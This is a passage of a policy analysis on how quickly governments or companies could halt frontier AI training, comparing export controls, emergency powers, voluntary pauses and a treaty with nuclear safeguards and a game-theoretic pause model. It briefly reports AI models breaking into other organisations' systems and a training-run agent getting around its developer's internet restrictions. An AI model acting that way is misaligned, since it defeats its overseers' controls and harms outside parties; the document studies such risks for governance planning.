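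Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Commerce had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software wasn't an export. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests the law didn't already cover it. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court had little time to decide whether they were legal.

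The government's informal influence may go further than its legal powers. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. A president could ask a company to stop a training run in the same way, and it might agree to avoid trouble elsewhere. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which an open fight with the administration could have disrupted. A company with less to lose might refuse, as Anthropic did until the letter arrived.

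### Other emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. He might use it to cut an AI company off from foreign customers or investors. The act is poorly suited to the threat of an American company losing control of its own model in an American data centre. It also bars controls on "informational materials", and the customer that sued over the June letter argued that an AI model and its answers qualify.

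The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president more power over the domestic economy. The president can make companies accept contracts and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. The government used the act to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. In principle, a president might assign a data centre's chips to other work, which would stop any training run using them. The act is probably the closest that existing law comes to a power over domestic training.

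A court might well reject that reading, since Congress designed the act to get things made. AEI's *Would it even be constitutional to pause AI* finds no clear provision for stopping a domestically developed AI system in either the act or the president's emergency powers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used only the act's power to gather information, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Bullock et al. (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, rank both acts and the export regulations among the most promising existing powers for overseeing frontier AI, but oversight is a much broader aim than stopping a training run.

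The act is also less dependable than it looks. It once let the government requisition property, which might have included data centres, but Taxpayers for Common Sense says Congress let that power expire in 1953. The remaining powers lapsed for part of autumn 2025, and most were due to expire again on September 30, 2026. A bill to extend them for five years would add conditions to the allocation power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

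A president could order a halt without clear authority and wait for someone to sue. In April 1952, Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later because Congress hadn't given him that power. Eight weeks without dangerous training could be very useful in an emergency. But a company might get a court to block the halt sooner, and losing the case would make the next attempt harder.

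In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) also argue that the authority to restrict AI research has to come from Congress. They think the First Amendment's protection of speech likely covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. A statute that stopped training runs would therefore probably hold up better in court than one that stopped researchers from publishing their methods.

### The companies' own pauses

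Companies do not need legal authority to stop their own training. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in the months after their models broke into other organisations' systems.

| Company | What it paused | When | Over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning for its latest models | Two weeks, announced August 18 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until August 28 | Yes |
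| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, reported August 31 | Probably |
| Anthropic | External tests of hacking skills | Reported August 31 | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Other work on its most capable models | Announced by September 25 | Unclear |

Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The August pause covered only the reinforcement learning OpenAI called deployment-focused, meaning it prepared models for release. OpenAI reports the August 28 restart in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic describes its measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

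The September pause was broader. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), on September 20 an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and announced within five days that it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. If "with tool-use" applies to the whole list, training without tools could continue. News agencies reported only that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models.

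OpenAI set no end date for its pause. It said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which leaves the decision entirely to OpenAI. The company may be the best judge of its own safeguards, but it also loses the most money by waiting. The pause did not restrain any other developer.

On September 29, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures could help someone notice a danger sooner. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Its reported terms also don't require the companies to stop training.

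### How these routes compare with a treaty halt

The next table assumes that governments have already ratified the treaty, passed the statutes, written the rules and set up inspections.

| | Export-control letter | Defense Production Act order | Company pause | Treaty halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours | Perhaps days, untested | Days | Days or weeks after the trigger |
| Can it stop domestic training? | No | Perhaps | Yes, at that company | Yes, in every member state |
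| How long it lasts | Until officials lift it | Until a court blocks it or the act lapses | Until the company ends it | As long as the treaty provides |
| Legal strength | Doubtful for model access | Doubtful | None | Strong, though states can withdraw |
| Assurance to China | Very little | Little | Very little | Depends on inspections |

The government acted impressively fast in the June case, but it relied on earlier preparation. Congress had passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, and Commerce already had regulations, penalties and officials to apply them. The letter applied this existing system to a new purpose. If Congress had passed a halt statute eight years earlier, an order to stop training might have worked just as fast.

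The suspension was also unusually easy to check, because anyone could try to open Fable 5 and see that it was gone. Outsiders can't tell in this way whether a company has stopped a training run. China would have even less reason to believe a pause that an American company had announced and supervised itself, and could end on its own. China would probably want inspectors to confirm that the chips were idle or doing harmless work.

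None of the three faster routes requires China to stop anything, which limits how long Americans would tolerate them. The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* gives the United States a 12-month lead. If only the United States stopped, it would lose about a twentieth of that lead in 18 days and all of it in a year.

A short pause could also hold back much more progress late in a takeoff than early on, provided that every leading developer took part. In Chan and colleagues' accelerating takeoff, two weeks is about a tenth of the time software quality takes to double for the first time, but nearly all of the time the ninth doubling takes. A company that paused alone would therefore also fall much further behind its rivals if it did so near the end.

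### Which delays they could replace

An export-control letter can replace the statute, the agency rule and the order if the aim is to keep a finished model from foreign users, but it cannot replace any of them if the aim is to halt training. An order under the Defense Production Act might replace the statute and rule for a few weeks, if the president was willing to defend it in court and officials knew which data centres to name.

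A company that pauses voluntarily can stop its own training runs at once, without waiting for an order. A voluntary pause doesn't replace the inspections, and it covers only the companies that choose to take part, so one determined competitor could keep increasing the danger.

These measures are most useful as a stopgap while a legislature acts. Of the seven crisis statutes compared earlier, two became law within 14 days of the crisis and four within 45. A six-week pause by all the leading American developers could therefore cover the wait for an emergency statute, if someone had already drafted it and an agency knew where the training was taking place. A pause to cover the wait for a treaty would have to last two years in the fast case and almost six in the middle one, if negotiations began only after the alarm.

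## How nuclear safeguards match response time to warning time

Nuclear inspectors have compared warning time with response time for decades. A country with a civilian nuclear programme could secretly divert some of its material to make a bomb, so inspectors need to detect the diversion before the bomb is ready.

### Conversion times and detection goals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) begins with the amount of material that might be enough for one bomb, which it calls a *significant quantity*. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency then estimates the *conversion time*, the time a state would need to turn that material into the metal parts of a weapon. It assumes the state has already built the necessary plants, practised on dummy parts, and made and tested the rest of the device.

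In its 2001 safeguards glossary, the IAEA writes that the time taken to detect a diversion should roughly match the conversion time. It sets these goals:

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides, other compounds or scrap | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
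| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium, and thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The goals apply to states that have no Additional Protocol in force, or where the agency hasn't concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material. The agency may accept slower detection in other states. In the early 2000s, it began developing separate inspection approaches for individual states.

For the most dangerous material, the agency's detection deadline only loosely matches the conversion time. A state that diverted plutonium metal just after an inspection could finish the weapon parts about three weeks before that deadline. The conversion time excludes moving the material and assembling the bomb, so the bomb itself would be ready slightly closer to the deadline.

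Even if the detection time D exactly matched the warning time W, the margin M = W − (D + A) would be −A, leaving no time to respond. Inspectors would raise the alarm just as the weapon parts were ready, and governments would only then start deciding what to do.

The agency also chose its error rates in advance. When it checked a state's nuclear accounts, it aimed for a 90% chance of detecting a diversion where it wanted high assurance and 20% where it accepted low assurance. It usually set the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less. Safety institutes would also need to set their error rates before a trigger, or governments could argue about them after seeing the test results.

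None of this helps with a plant that inspectors don't know about. Some states with comprehensive safeguards turned out to have undeclared material and activities at undeclared sites. The agency responded in the 1990s by seeking wider access, which led to the Additional Protocol. A hidden data centre would cause the same problem for an AI treaty.

### The year of warning in the Iran deal

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran started with the time a response would take. They used *breakout time*, the time Iran would need to produce enough fissile material for one weapon. The White House said that this was then two to three months and that the framework agreed in April 2015 would extend it to at least a year, for at least ten years. According to Arms Control Today's *News Analysis*, "enough" meant 25 kg of uranium enriched above 90%. Breakout time therefore ends roughly when the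 conversion time for that uranium begins.

The year was supposed to give other countries time to act. Iran Watch's *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?* quotes Secretary of State John Kerry as saying in October 2014 that it "gives us the opportunity to respond". The Washington Institute notes that the United States considered a year long enough to organise a diplomatic or military response. Since governments couldn't respond much faster, the negotiators increased the time Iran would need to get a bomb. Iran would cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg and put its excess centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, into monitored storage.

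Critics thought officials would use up much of the year before acting. In *The Iran Time Bomb*, a Washington Post op-ed, former CIA director Michael Hayden and two co-authors warned that it could take months before the director of national intelligence was confident enough to present a case to the president. If inspectors noticed a violation after one month and intelligence agencies took another four to confirm it, seven months would remain. With the old breakout time, Iran would have had its material before the agencies finished.

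Iran Watch argues that a year is too short for new sanctions to work, so the deal depended on the threat of force. A speaker in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-677* made the same objection, saying that the only option left would probably be military. A year could thus be plenty of time for an air strike but far too little for sanctions. Similarly, the warning time before AI loss of control might be long enough to enforce an existing halt but not to negotiate one.

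### Iklé's question

In "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961), the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that catching a violator achieves little unless the violator ends up worse off, because a government will still cheat if it expects to discourage, evade or put up with the response. He had made the same case in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960).

Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, describes the responses Iklé considered. Iklé had little faith in world opinion, because people forget quickly, and he expected sanctions to be hard to sustain. He divided military responses into *restorative* measures, which return the injured country to where it would have been without the treaty, and *punitive* ones, which go further. He thought restoration alone was a weak deterrent, because the cheat would at worst break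 even ("heads you lose, tails we're even").

Suppose that successful cheating is worth 10 points to a government, and that if inspectors catch it, the other side merely restores the balance, so the cheating government gets zero. Even with a 90% chance of being caught, cheating is worth one point on average. If the other side also imposes a modest penalty of five points, cheating loses 3.5 points on average. Without a penalty, better inspections can never make cheating a losing choice, because even a government that is certain to be caught ends up with zero.

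Penalties also burden the country that imposes them. Iklé wrote that this country must show that it is ready to spend more on defence and to risk a more intense arms race. Roberts adds that other governments have often doubted American evidence of violations, partly because disputing the evidence is easier than joining in the punishment.

Disputes over known violations can last a very long time. National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018) examines four of them:

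| Case | Period studied |
|---|---|
| German violations of the Versailles Treaty's disarmament clauses | 1919–1935 |
| Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, against the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1983–1993 |
| Iraqi violations, real and apparent, of UN resolutions on weapons of mass destruction | 1991–2003 |
| North Korean violations of several nuclear agreements | 1992–2009 |

Each of these famous cases lasted at least ten years. They are probably much worse than average, but they show that detection doesn't necessarily lead to a quick response. If a safety institute detected dangerous training in a country that refused to stop it, even a one-year delay would use up most of the 17-month takeoff in Chan and colleagues' example.

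### Gan's model of an AI pause

The economist Li Gan applies the same reasoning to AI in *Agreements Have a Clock*. If two countries pause their AI programmes and the weaker one secretly resumes, the leader has to discover this and restart its own programme before the weaker one catches up.

Gan takes several inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the takeoff from an automated coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the *hazard*, the accumulated month-by-month danger, falls in the second half of the model's capability scale. Because AI progress accelerates sharply, this half takes only the last three months.

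These figures imply about a 29% chance of catastrophe in the first 15 months. If none has happened by then, the chance in the last three months is about 65%. A halt triggered at month 15 that took three months to activate would therefore take effect only after the most dangerous period had ended.

The rival starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Let F be the leader's capability and R the rival's. Then the rival's progress is

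dR/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(R) + δ × (F − R)

The first term is the rival's own research. It grows with the rival's stock of chips, at rate γ, and with φ(R), which measures how much its existing AI helps. The second term is what the rival learns or copies from the leader, which closes 10.6% of the gap each month. This supplies 81% of the rival's progress at first, but as the gap narrows there is less left to copy, so the last part of the catch-up is slow.

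During a pause, both countries keep adding chips. A rival that waits before cheating starts from the same capability but has more hardware, so it catches up faster. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. The rival's own research would therefore run twice as fast after a year and four times as fast after two. Copying doesn't speed up this way, so the catch-up time falls by about half over two years rather than by three-quarters.

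Inspections have to improve as this time shrinks. In the model, each country gets 2.5 points for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for an open race. If a country is caught cheating in time, the result is an open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, because its expected value is then 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as for keeping the agreement.

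The next table converts that 32% into how quickly inspectors would have to find a secret programme, on average.

| Months into the pause | Rival's catch-up time (months) | Average time to find cheating that would deter it (months) | Would both countries pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | No |

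Each country gains 1.5 points from avoiding the race, so it won't spend more than that on inspections. At the assumed cost, 1.5 points buys inspections that find cheating after 18 months on average. These inspections deter a rival only if it needs at least 6.89 months to catch up, and the catch-up time falls below this at month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement worthwhile until month 31.8 of the planned 36. If the cost doubled, the countries would never enter the agreement.

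Each month the leader needs to restart its programme also shortens the agreement by about four months. The last workable date moves from month 18.9 to 14.8 if the restart takes one month, and to 10.9 if it takes two. This supports Iklé's argument for preparing the response beforehand.

In the model, the leader responds to a violation by returning to the race. This is a restorative response, the kind Iklé thought too weak, but it deters here because both countries badly want to avoid the race. The leader must also be willing to return to it, however. At the catastrophe risk in the AI Futures Project's example, a race would have an 80% chance of ending in disaster, and Gan finds that the leader would at first prefer to keep waiting even after catching its rival breaking the agreement. Its threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research. At the standard monitoring cost, the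 agreement works from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

A 32% chance of detection also means that an attempt to cheat has a 68% chance of success. That might be acceptable if the threat stopped governments from trying. To keep the chance of success below 5%, governments would need inspections that found cheating within four months on average, even at the start of the pause. By the model's formula, these inspections would cost about four and a half times what either country would pay.

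### How far to trust the dates

The model's inputs are scenario assumptions, and Gan writes that the values given to survival and strategic control are not based on evidence. The model's figures in months can be used to compare sets of assumptions, but not to predict how long a real treaty would last.

The last workable date for an agreement depends much more on some assumptions than on others. Doubling the length of the takeoff moves it only from month 18.9 to month 19.1, but if compute doubles every three months instead of six, it falls to month 10.9. If the rival has as many chips as the leader and does all its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months, and no agreement works at the standard monitoring cost. A verified promise by both countries to do the same safety research would move the date back to month 25.5.

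The model also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive. In its calibration, a rival that cheats from the first day passes the leader during the pause, but the leader restarts and still reaches the end of the takeoff first. If all that matters is who finishes first, cheating doesn't give this rival a decisive advantage.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

AI has no agreed equivalent of a significant quantity. The IAEA's figures are partly a convention, but they are based on the physics of bombs, and the agency's 2001 and 2022 glossaries give the same quantities and conversion times. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a model that could escape control, and negotiators would have to keep lowering any threshold they set.

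Software is also harder to account for than plutonium because it is easy to copy. If someone removes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, inspectors can find the shortfall by measuring what remains. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so there is no shortfall to find. Inspectors could check every declared data centre and still be unable to show that no copy exists elsewhere.

Gan's model could also greatly overestimate the catch-up time if the rival steals the leader's weights. In the model, the rival learns from the leader gradually, but a rival with the stolen weights and the chips to run them could close most of the gap at once.

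Chips are a better match for nuclear material because inspectors can count them. Negotiators gained time by shrinking Iran's stock of uranium and centrifuges, and an AI treaty could do something similar by limiting the stock of chips. In Gan's equation, the catch-up time stops shrinking if the rival's research capacity stops growing. But chips have many harmless uses, so countries would give up a lot by agreeing not to buy more.

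Finally, nuclear safeguards are meant to catch a government that has decided to cheat, and the threat of punishment may change its mind. A developer, by contrast, could lose control of its AI while trying to obey every rule. Penalties might make the developer more careful, but they can't deter an accident it doesn't foresee.

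## Which steps must be finished before a trigger

The negotiators of the Iran deal could compare how long Iran would need to build a bomb with how long a response would take. This comparison is rougher for AI, because the warning time could be anything from a few months to ten years or more. But the typical delays in bringing a halt into effect are known well enough to work out which preparations would have to be finished beforehand for each length of warning.

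### The margin for each state of preparation

The next table gives one middling delay for each step, and then the time that step takes together with every step after it.

| Step | Months | Months including all later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate and sign the treaty | 48 | 126 |
| Ratify it and bring it into force | 23 | 78 |
| Pass the statute | 18 | 55 |
| Write the agency rules | 36 | 37 |
| Order companies to stop and check that they have | 1 | 1 |

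The 48-month figure is Guest's estimate in *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (2023). The 23-month figure is the median for the agreements on KEI's list that don't concern intellectual property. Congress took 18 months after ratification to pass the chemical weapons statute, and 36 months is the middle of the two-to-four-year range for an agency rule. The last figure is a guess for a step that should take days or weeks. Judging by the AI incidents of 2026, getting from the first sign of danger to an official finding adds about four months.

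Subtracting these delays from four possible warning times gives the following margins, in months. No source has published these margins.

| Warning time | Nothing agreed | Treaty in force, no statute | Statute, no rules | Everything ready except the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | −127 | −56 | −38 | −2 |
| 18 months | −112 | −41 | −23 | +13 |
| 5 years | −70 | +1 | +19 | +55 |
| 10 years | −10 | +61 | +79 | +115 |

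The accelerating takeoff in Chan and colleagues' example lasts about eighteen months. With that much warning, a halt takes effect in time only if governments have already finished every step except giving the order. Five years is enough for governments that have a treaty but no statute, but only by one month, which is far smaller than the errors in the inputs. If governments have agreed nothing, even ten years is slightly too short.

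Even full preparation isn't enough with three months of warning, because the institutes take longer than that to reach their finding. For the halt to arrive in time, they would have to reach it within two months, which would require faster detection rather than better law.

### A rule for what can wait

A step must be finished before the trigger if that step and all later ones would together take longer than the warning time that remains at the trigger.

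With five years of warning, 56 months remain once the institutes have made their finding. The statute, the rules and the order take 55 months, so they could wait until the trigger with one month to spare. Ratification brings the total to 78 months, so the treaty must already be in force at the trigger. With 18 months of warning, only 14 months remain, which is too few for the rules alone, since they take 36. With ten years of warning, diplomats could still be negotiating at the trigger if they had started at least ten months earlier.

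Nobody will know at the trigger how much warning is left, so governments have to choose a length of warning to prepare for. Preparing for an 18-month warning also covers one of five or ten years, but preparing for a ten-year warning is useless if only 18 months remain. A government that thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely but possible therefore has good reason to prepare for one, as long as the preparation costs much less than a halt.

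### Parallel work, and why medians don't add up

The totals assume that each step starts only when the previous one ends. If Congress and the regulator instead did their 54 months of work while diplomats negotiated and states ratified, the process would take 72 months rather than 126. Ten years of warning would then leave a margin of 44 months, though five years would still be 16 months too short.

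But Congress may not want to pass a law implementing a treaty before its terms are settled. If the domestic work began only at signature, the process would take 103 months, leaving 13 months of a ten-year warning.

Adding up the median delays for several steps also tends to understate the median total. Suppose two steps each have a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five. The median for each step is one year, so adding the medians gives two years. But the chance that both steps are quick is only 36%, and the median total is six years. Treaty delays are similarly skewed, with many quick cases and a few very slow ones, so the sum of 126 months is probably too low.

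The average delays for each step can be added to get the average total delay, but that total is little help in estimating the chance of finishing by a given date, and long delays in different steps tend to occur together. A Senate that is reluctant to approve the treaty will probably be reluctant to pass the statute too.

When work proceeds in parallel, the halt has to wait for the last branch to finish. If the treaty and the domestic law each have a 50% chance of being ready by 2033, and the two are independent, the chance that both are ready by then is only 25%.

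### The chance of a signature in time

Guest's median of four years and 90% interval of two to eight fit a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. The chance of a signature within t years is then

P = Φ(ln(t/4) / 0.42)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and 0.42 is the spread that the interval implies. For 18 months this gives about 1%, and for five years about 70%.

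Guest puts the chance of serious talks at 40%. Once that is included, the chance of a signature is less than half a percent within 18 months, 28% within five years and only 39% within ten. With a long warning, the main doubt is whether the two governments want a deal at all, and more time does little to change that.

A treaty signed within five years could still take effect too late. Suppose the institutes make their finding after four months, serious talks begin that day, and all the domestic law is ready. If the treaty applies provisionally from signature, diplomats have 55 months to sign it and a 63% chance of doing so. If it takes another 23 months to enter into force, they have only 32 months, and the chance falls to 17%. A clause on provisional application is therefore one of the most valuable that negotiators could draft in advance.

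A follow-up to Guest's work, also from 2023, estimated at least a 40% chance that there would be enough time to put such an agreement into effect before it stopped being useful. It considered three ways the agreement could become useless: powerful AI might no longer need many chips, AI might take over political systems, or the economy might depend on AI too heavily for anyone to regulate it. It estimated a 60% to 80% chance that the last of these would happen before transformative AI (AI that could push world growth above 20% a year), probably about two years before.

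The 40% is the forecaster's best guess, not a calculation from the other numbers, and it depends heavily on when transformative AI arrives. The forecast relied on a review of earlier predictions with a median of 2045. If leaders had become alarmed in 2026, they would have signed an agreement in about 2030, and oversight would be working by about 2031. That is more than a decade before the agreement would stop being useful, around 2043, if transformative AI arrives in 2045. But if it arrives in 2030, the agreement would stop being useful in 2028, before anyone had signed it.

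The forecast also covers only whether there would be enough time, not whether governments would use it. If the two are independent, multiplying the 40% by Guest's 40% for serious talks gives a 16% chance of both.

### How long oversight takes to start

The same 2023 forecast is one of the few estimates of how long AI inspections would take to begin. Its author expected the first inspection about six months after governments created an inspection body, and full oversight after six to 12 months. With help from industry and earlier preparation, this might fall to one to three months. The forecaster based the six months on intuition, and used several treaties to show that governments can set up such bodies quickly.

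Founding a treaty body is much easier than getting its inspectors access to sites, so the examples support less than they seem to. Governments created a commission for the nuclear test ban in 1996, but it still can't carry out on-site inspections because the treaty isn't in force.

If everything is to be ready except the order, inspectors must therefore already be at work. If they needed six to 12 months to get started, the margin with 18 months of warning would fall from 13 months to between one and seven. Governments can set up an inspectorate before a treaty is in place, since the IAEA existed for more than a decade before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it most of its present work.

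### Years ahead, months ahead and afterwards

If governments want a halt that works with 18 months of warning, they could divide the work roughly as follows.

| When | Steps |
|---|---|
| Years before the trigger | Bring the treaty into force, pass the statute, write the main rules, train inspectors, develop monitoring equipment, locate large groups of chips |
| Months before the trigger | Lower the compute threshold, install equipment in data centres, rehearse inspections, draft the orders |
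| After the trigger | Name the companies and training runs, find small groups of chips, decide what may restart, bring in more countries |

The chip inventory shows why some practical work belongs in the first row. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's researchers propose banning training above 10²⁴ operations and setting deadlines for bringing chips under monitoring. They measure groups of chips in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres.

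| Size of group (H100 equivalents) | Deadline for monitoring | Time it needs to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

Each deadline roughly matches the time a group of that size would need to finish a forbidden training run, much as the IAEA's detection goals roughly match its conversion times. The biggest sites are an exception because a data centre with 100,000 of these chips could reach the limit in under three hours, so inspectors would have to be there when the ban began.

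Nobody could meet the first two deadlines without preparing in advance. Under MIRI's draft, before the agreement enters into force, governments are expected to be tracking every group of more than 1,000 chips and to have trained staff and prepared secure buildings for chips that have to move. They can leave the smallest groups until later, because training anything dangerous on so few chips would take so long.

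The technology that would let two rival countries monitor each other's data centres needs another one to two years of development, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, expects that building international bodies for AI could take years or decades, although governments can do it in small steps and have already taken the first ones.

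Guest had similar priorities and was most enthusiastic about developing and testing ways to monitor compute. He also thought the easiest route to a deal was probably for the United States and its allies to agree informally on what they wanted and then negotiate a treaty with China. The allies could reach that informal agreement now, without waiting for China or a trigger.

### Would early rules go out of date?

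A treaty signed in 2029 might not be triggered until 2036, when its technical details would be seven years old. MIRI's draft uses an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, or by a factor of about 2,200 over seven years. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2029 would need fewer than 5 × 10²² in 2036, and a threshold that nobody had updated would not cover it.

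Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that a panel of experts should regularly revise the compute threshold using a broad set of tests. If a new model matched the previous best on those tests with less compute, the panel would lower the threshold. The Strategic Foresight Group similarly thinks countries could agree on a threshold of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations if they reviewed it as algorithms improved, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*.

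MIRI's researchers would let a technical body change definitions, subject to a veto by a council led by the United States and China. They would hold a full review only every three years. The compute needed could fall 27-fold between reviews, and they accept that the interval may have to be shorter.

Regularly revising the threshold works for steady progress but not for sudden jumps. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 at once, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A panel might learn of the next such invention only after companies had used it. If dangerous AI could eventually run on a few ordinary computers, neither a threshold nor an inventory of data centres would help.

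That is a serious weakness in any halt based on chips, but not much of a reason to delay. A government that waited would still have to write rules for whatever technology existed at the time, create the legal powers and hire the inspectors. The powers and inspectors would stay useful much longer than a numerical threshold. The sensible course is to put the duty to halt in the treaty and the threshold in an annex that officials can change within weeks.

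### Would governments honour a dormant duty?

A government that promises to halt later gives up very little on the day it signs. It has to make the sacrifice at the trigger, when it may have a different president and one country may be much further ahead than anyone had expected. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification can't give either state a reason to keep accepting an agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change.

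The history of arms control partly supports this worry. Astral Codex Ten points out that New START was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and that the Iran deal lasted barely two years. If such agreements usually survive for a decade or two at most, a conditional treaty's most effective years could pass before the trigger occurs.

The withdrawal clause matters more here than in most treaties. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must help to remove or disable its large groups of chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days. If 14 months of warning were left at the trigger and a country gave notice that day, MIRI's clause would bind it for 12 of those months, while a 90-day clause would release it after three. A country could break either clause, but it would have to do so openly or risk being caught.

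Governments could also make some duties apply from the treaty's first day. Companies would report their large training runs and admit inspectors every few months, even though nobody had to stop training yet. This would give inspectors practice. A country losing interest in the treaty would probably start by obstructing them, which would warn the others years before the halt was needed.

Hardware could make the promise harder to break. MIRI's researchers mention chips that work only while several governments keep approving them, and switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's data centres. Either would make withdrawal less attractive, but would also let each country cripple the other's AI in an unrelated dispute. Governments may be unwilling to accept that risk for a danger that hasn't yet appeared.

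### Would a crisis make governments faster?

The delays in the margin table come mostly from ordinary times, and frightened governments can act much faster. The next table shows the margins for 18 months of warning if every step happens at crisis speed. It assumes the two countries sign a treaty within two years and apply it immediately, Congress passes the statute in 45 days, as with the PATRIOT Act, and the regulator issues its rule in five weeks, as with the Nvidia export rule.

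| State of preparation | Margin at ordinary speed (months) | Margin at crisis speed (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing agreed | −112 | −14 |
| Treaty in force, no statute | −41 | +10 |
| Statute, no rules | −23 | +12 |
| Everything ready except the order | +13 | +13 |

At crisis speed, legislators could leave both the statute and the rules until after the trigger and lose only three months, which is a strong objection to the claim that they must vote years ahead. The treaty can't be left that late, because even in the fast case negotiations take longer than the whole warning time.

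But those speeds depended on existing drafts, agencies and legal exemptions, so a government that postponed the vote on a halt would still have to put these in place beforehand.

Astral Codex Ten cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes the future. On that view, a crisis makes early drafting more useful, because legislators in a hurry will probably pass whatever text exists.

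### Is waiting for a trigger the mistake?

MIRI's researchers reject the idea of a conditional halt altogether. Their paper includes the question "Why not wait and pause later?" and gives several answers:

- Nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities, so the trigger may come after such a model exists.
- Once it does, stopping further training isn't enough. Governments must also control the use of that model, which requires much more intrusive inspections.
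- A model that can automate AI research could find more efficient algorithms, which would offset limits on chips.
- Companies will have spread more chips around the world, and governments may have built secret data centres.

The first answer means that D could be longer than W, in which case no amount of legal preparation would help. The last two mean that waiting shortens W and lengthens A. A better-prepared treaty can reduce the problem of scattered chips by tracking them from the start, but it can't do much about the first answer, which would apply even if the order took a single day.

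The researchers admit, however, that there isn't yet enough political will for their agreement. As of mid-2025, they judged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt. Their agreement would also ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a strict limit given that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, was trained with about four times that amount. If governments refuse to give up so much today, a conditional halt may be the only kind they would realistically accept.

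MIRI's draft therefore outlines six stages that could lead to the full agreement, without giving dates. It presents them as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels between officials, disclose their most important AI systems to each other each year in confidence, and give notice of major training runs.
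3. They negotiate the limits on training and research, and test ways to check how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. Superintelligence is built safely.

A conditional treaty would need almost everything in the first three stages as well. The two approaches differ only at stage 4, where MIRI's halt begins at once and a conditional halt waits for a finding. People who disagree about the trigger could therefore work on the same preparations for several years. They would eventually have to settle the disagreement, because a government that has everything ready can still wait for better evidence until it is too late.

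### Plan A

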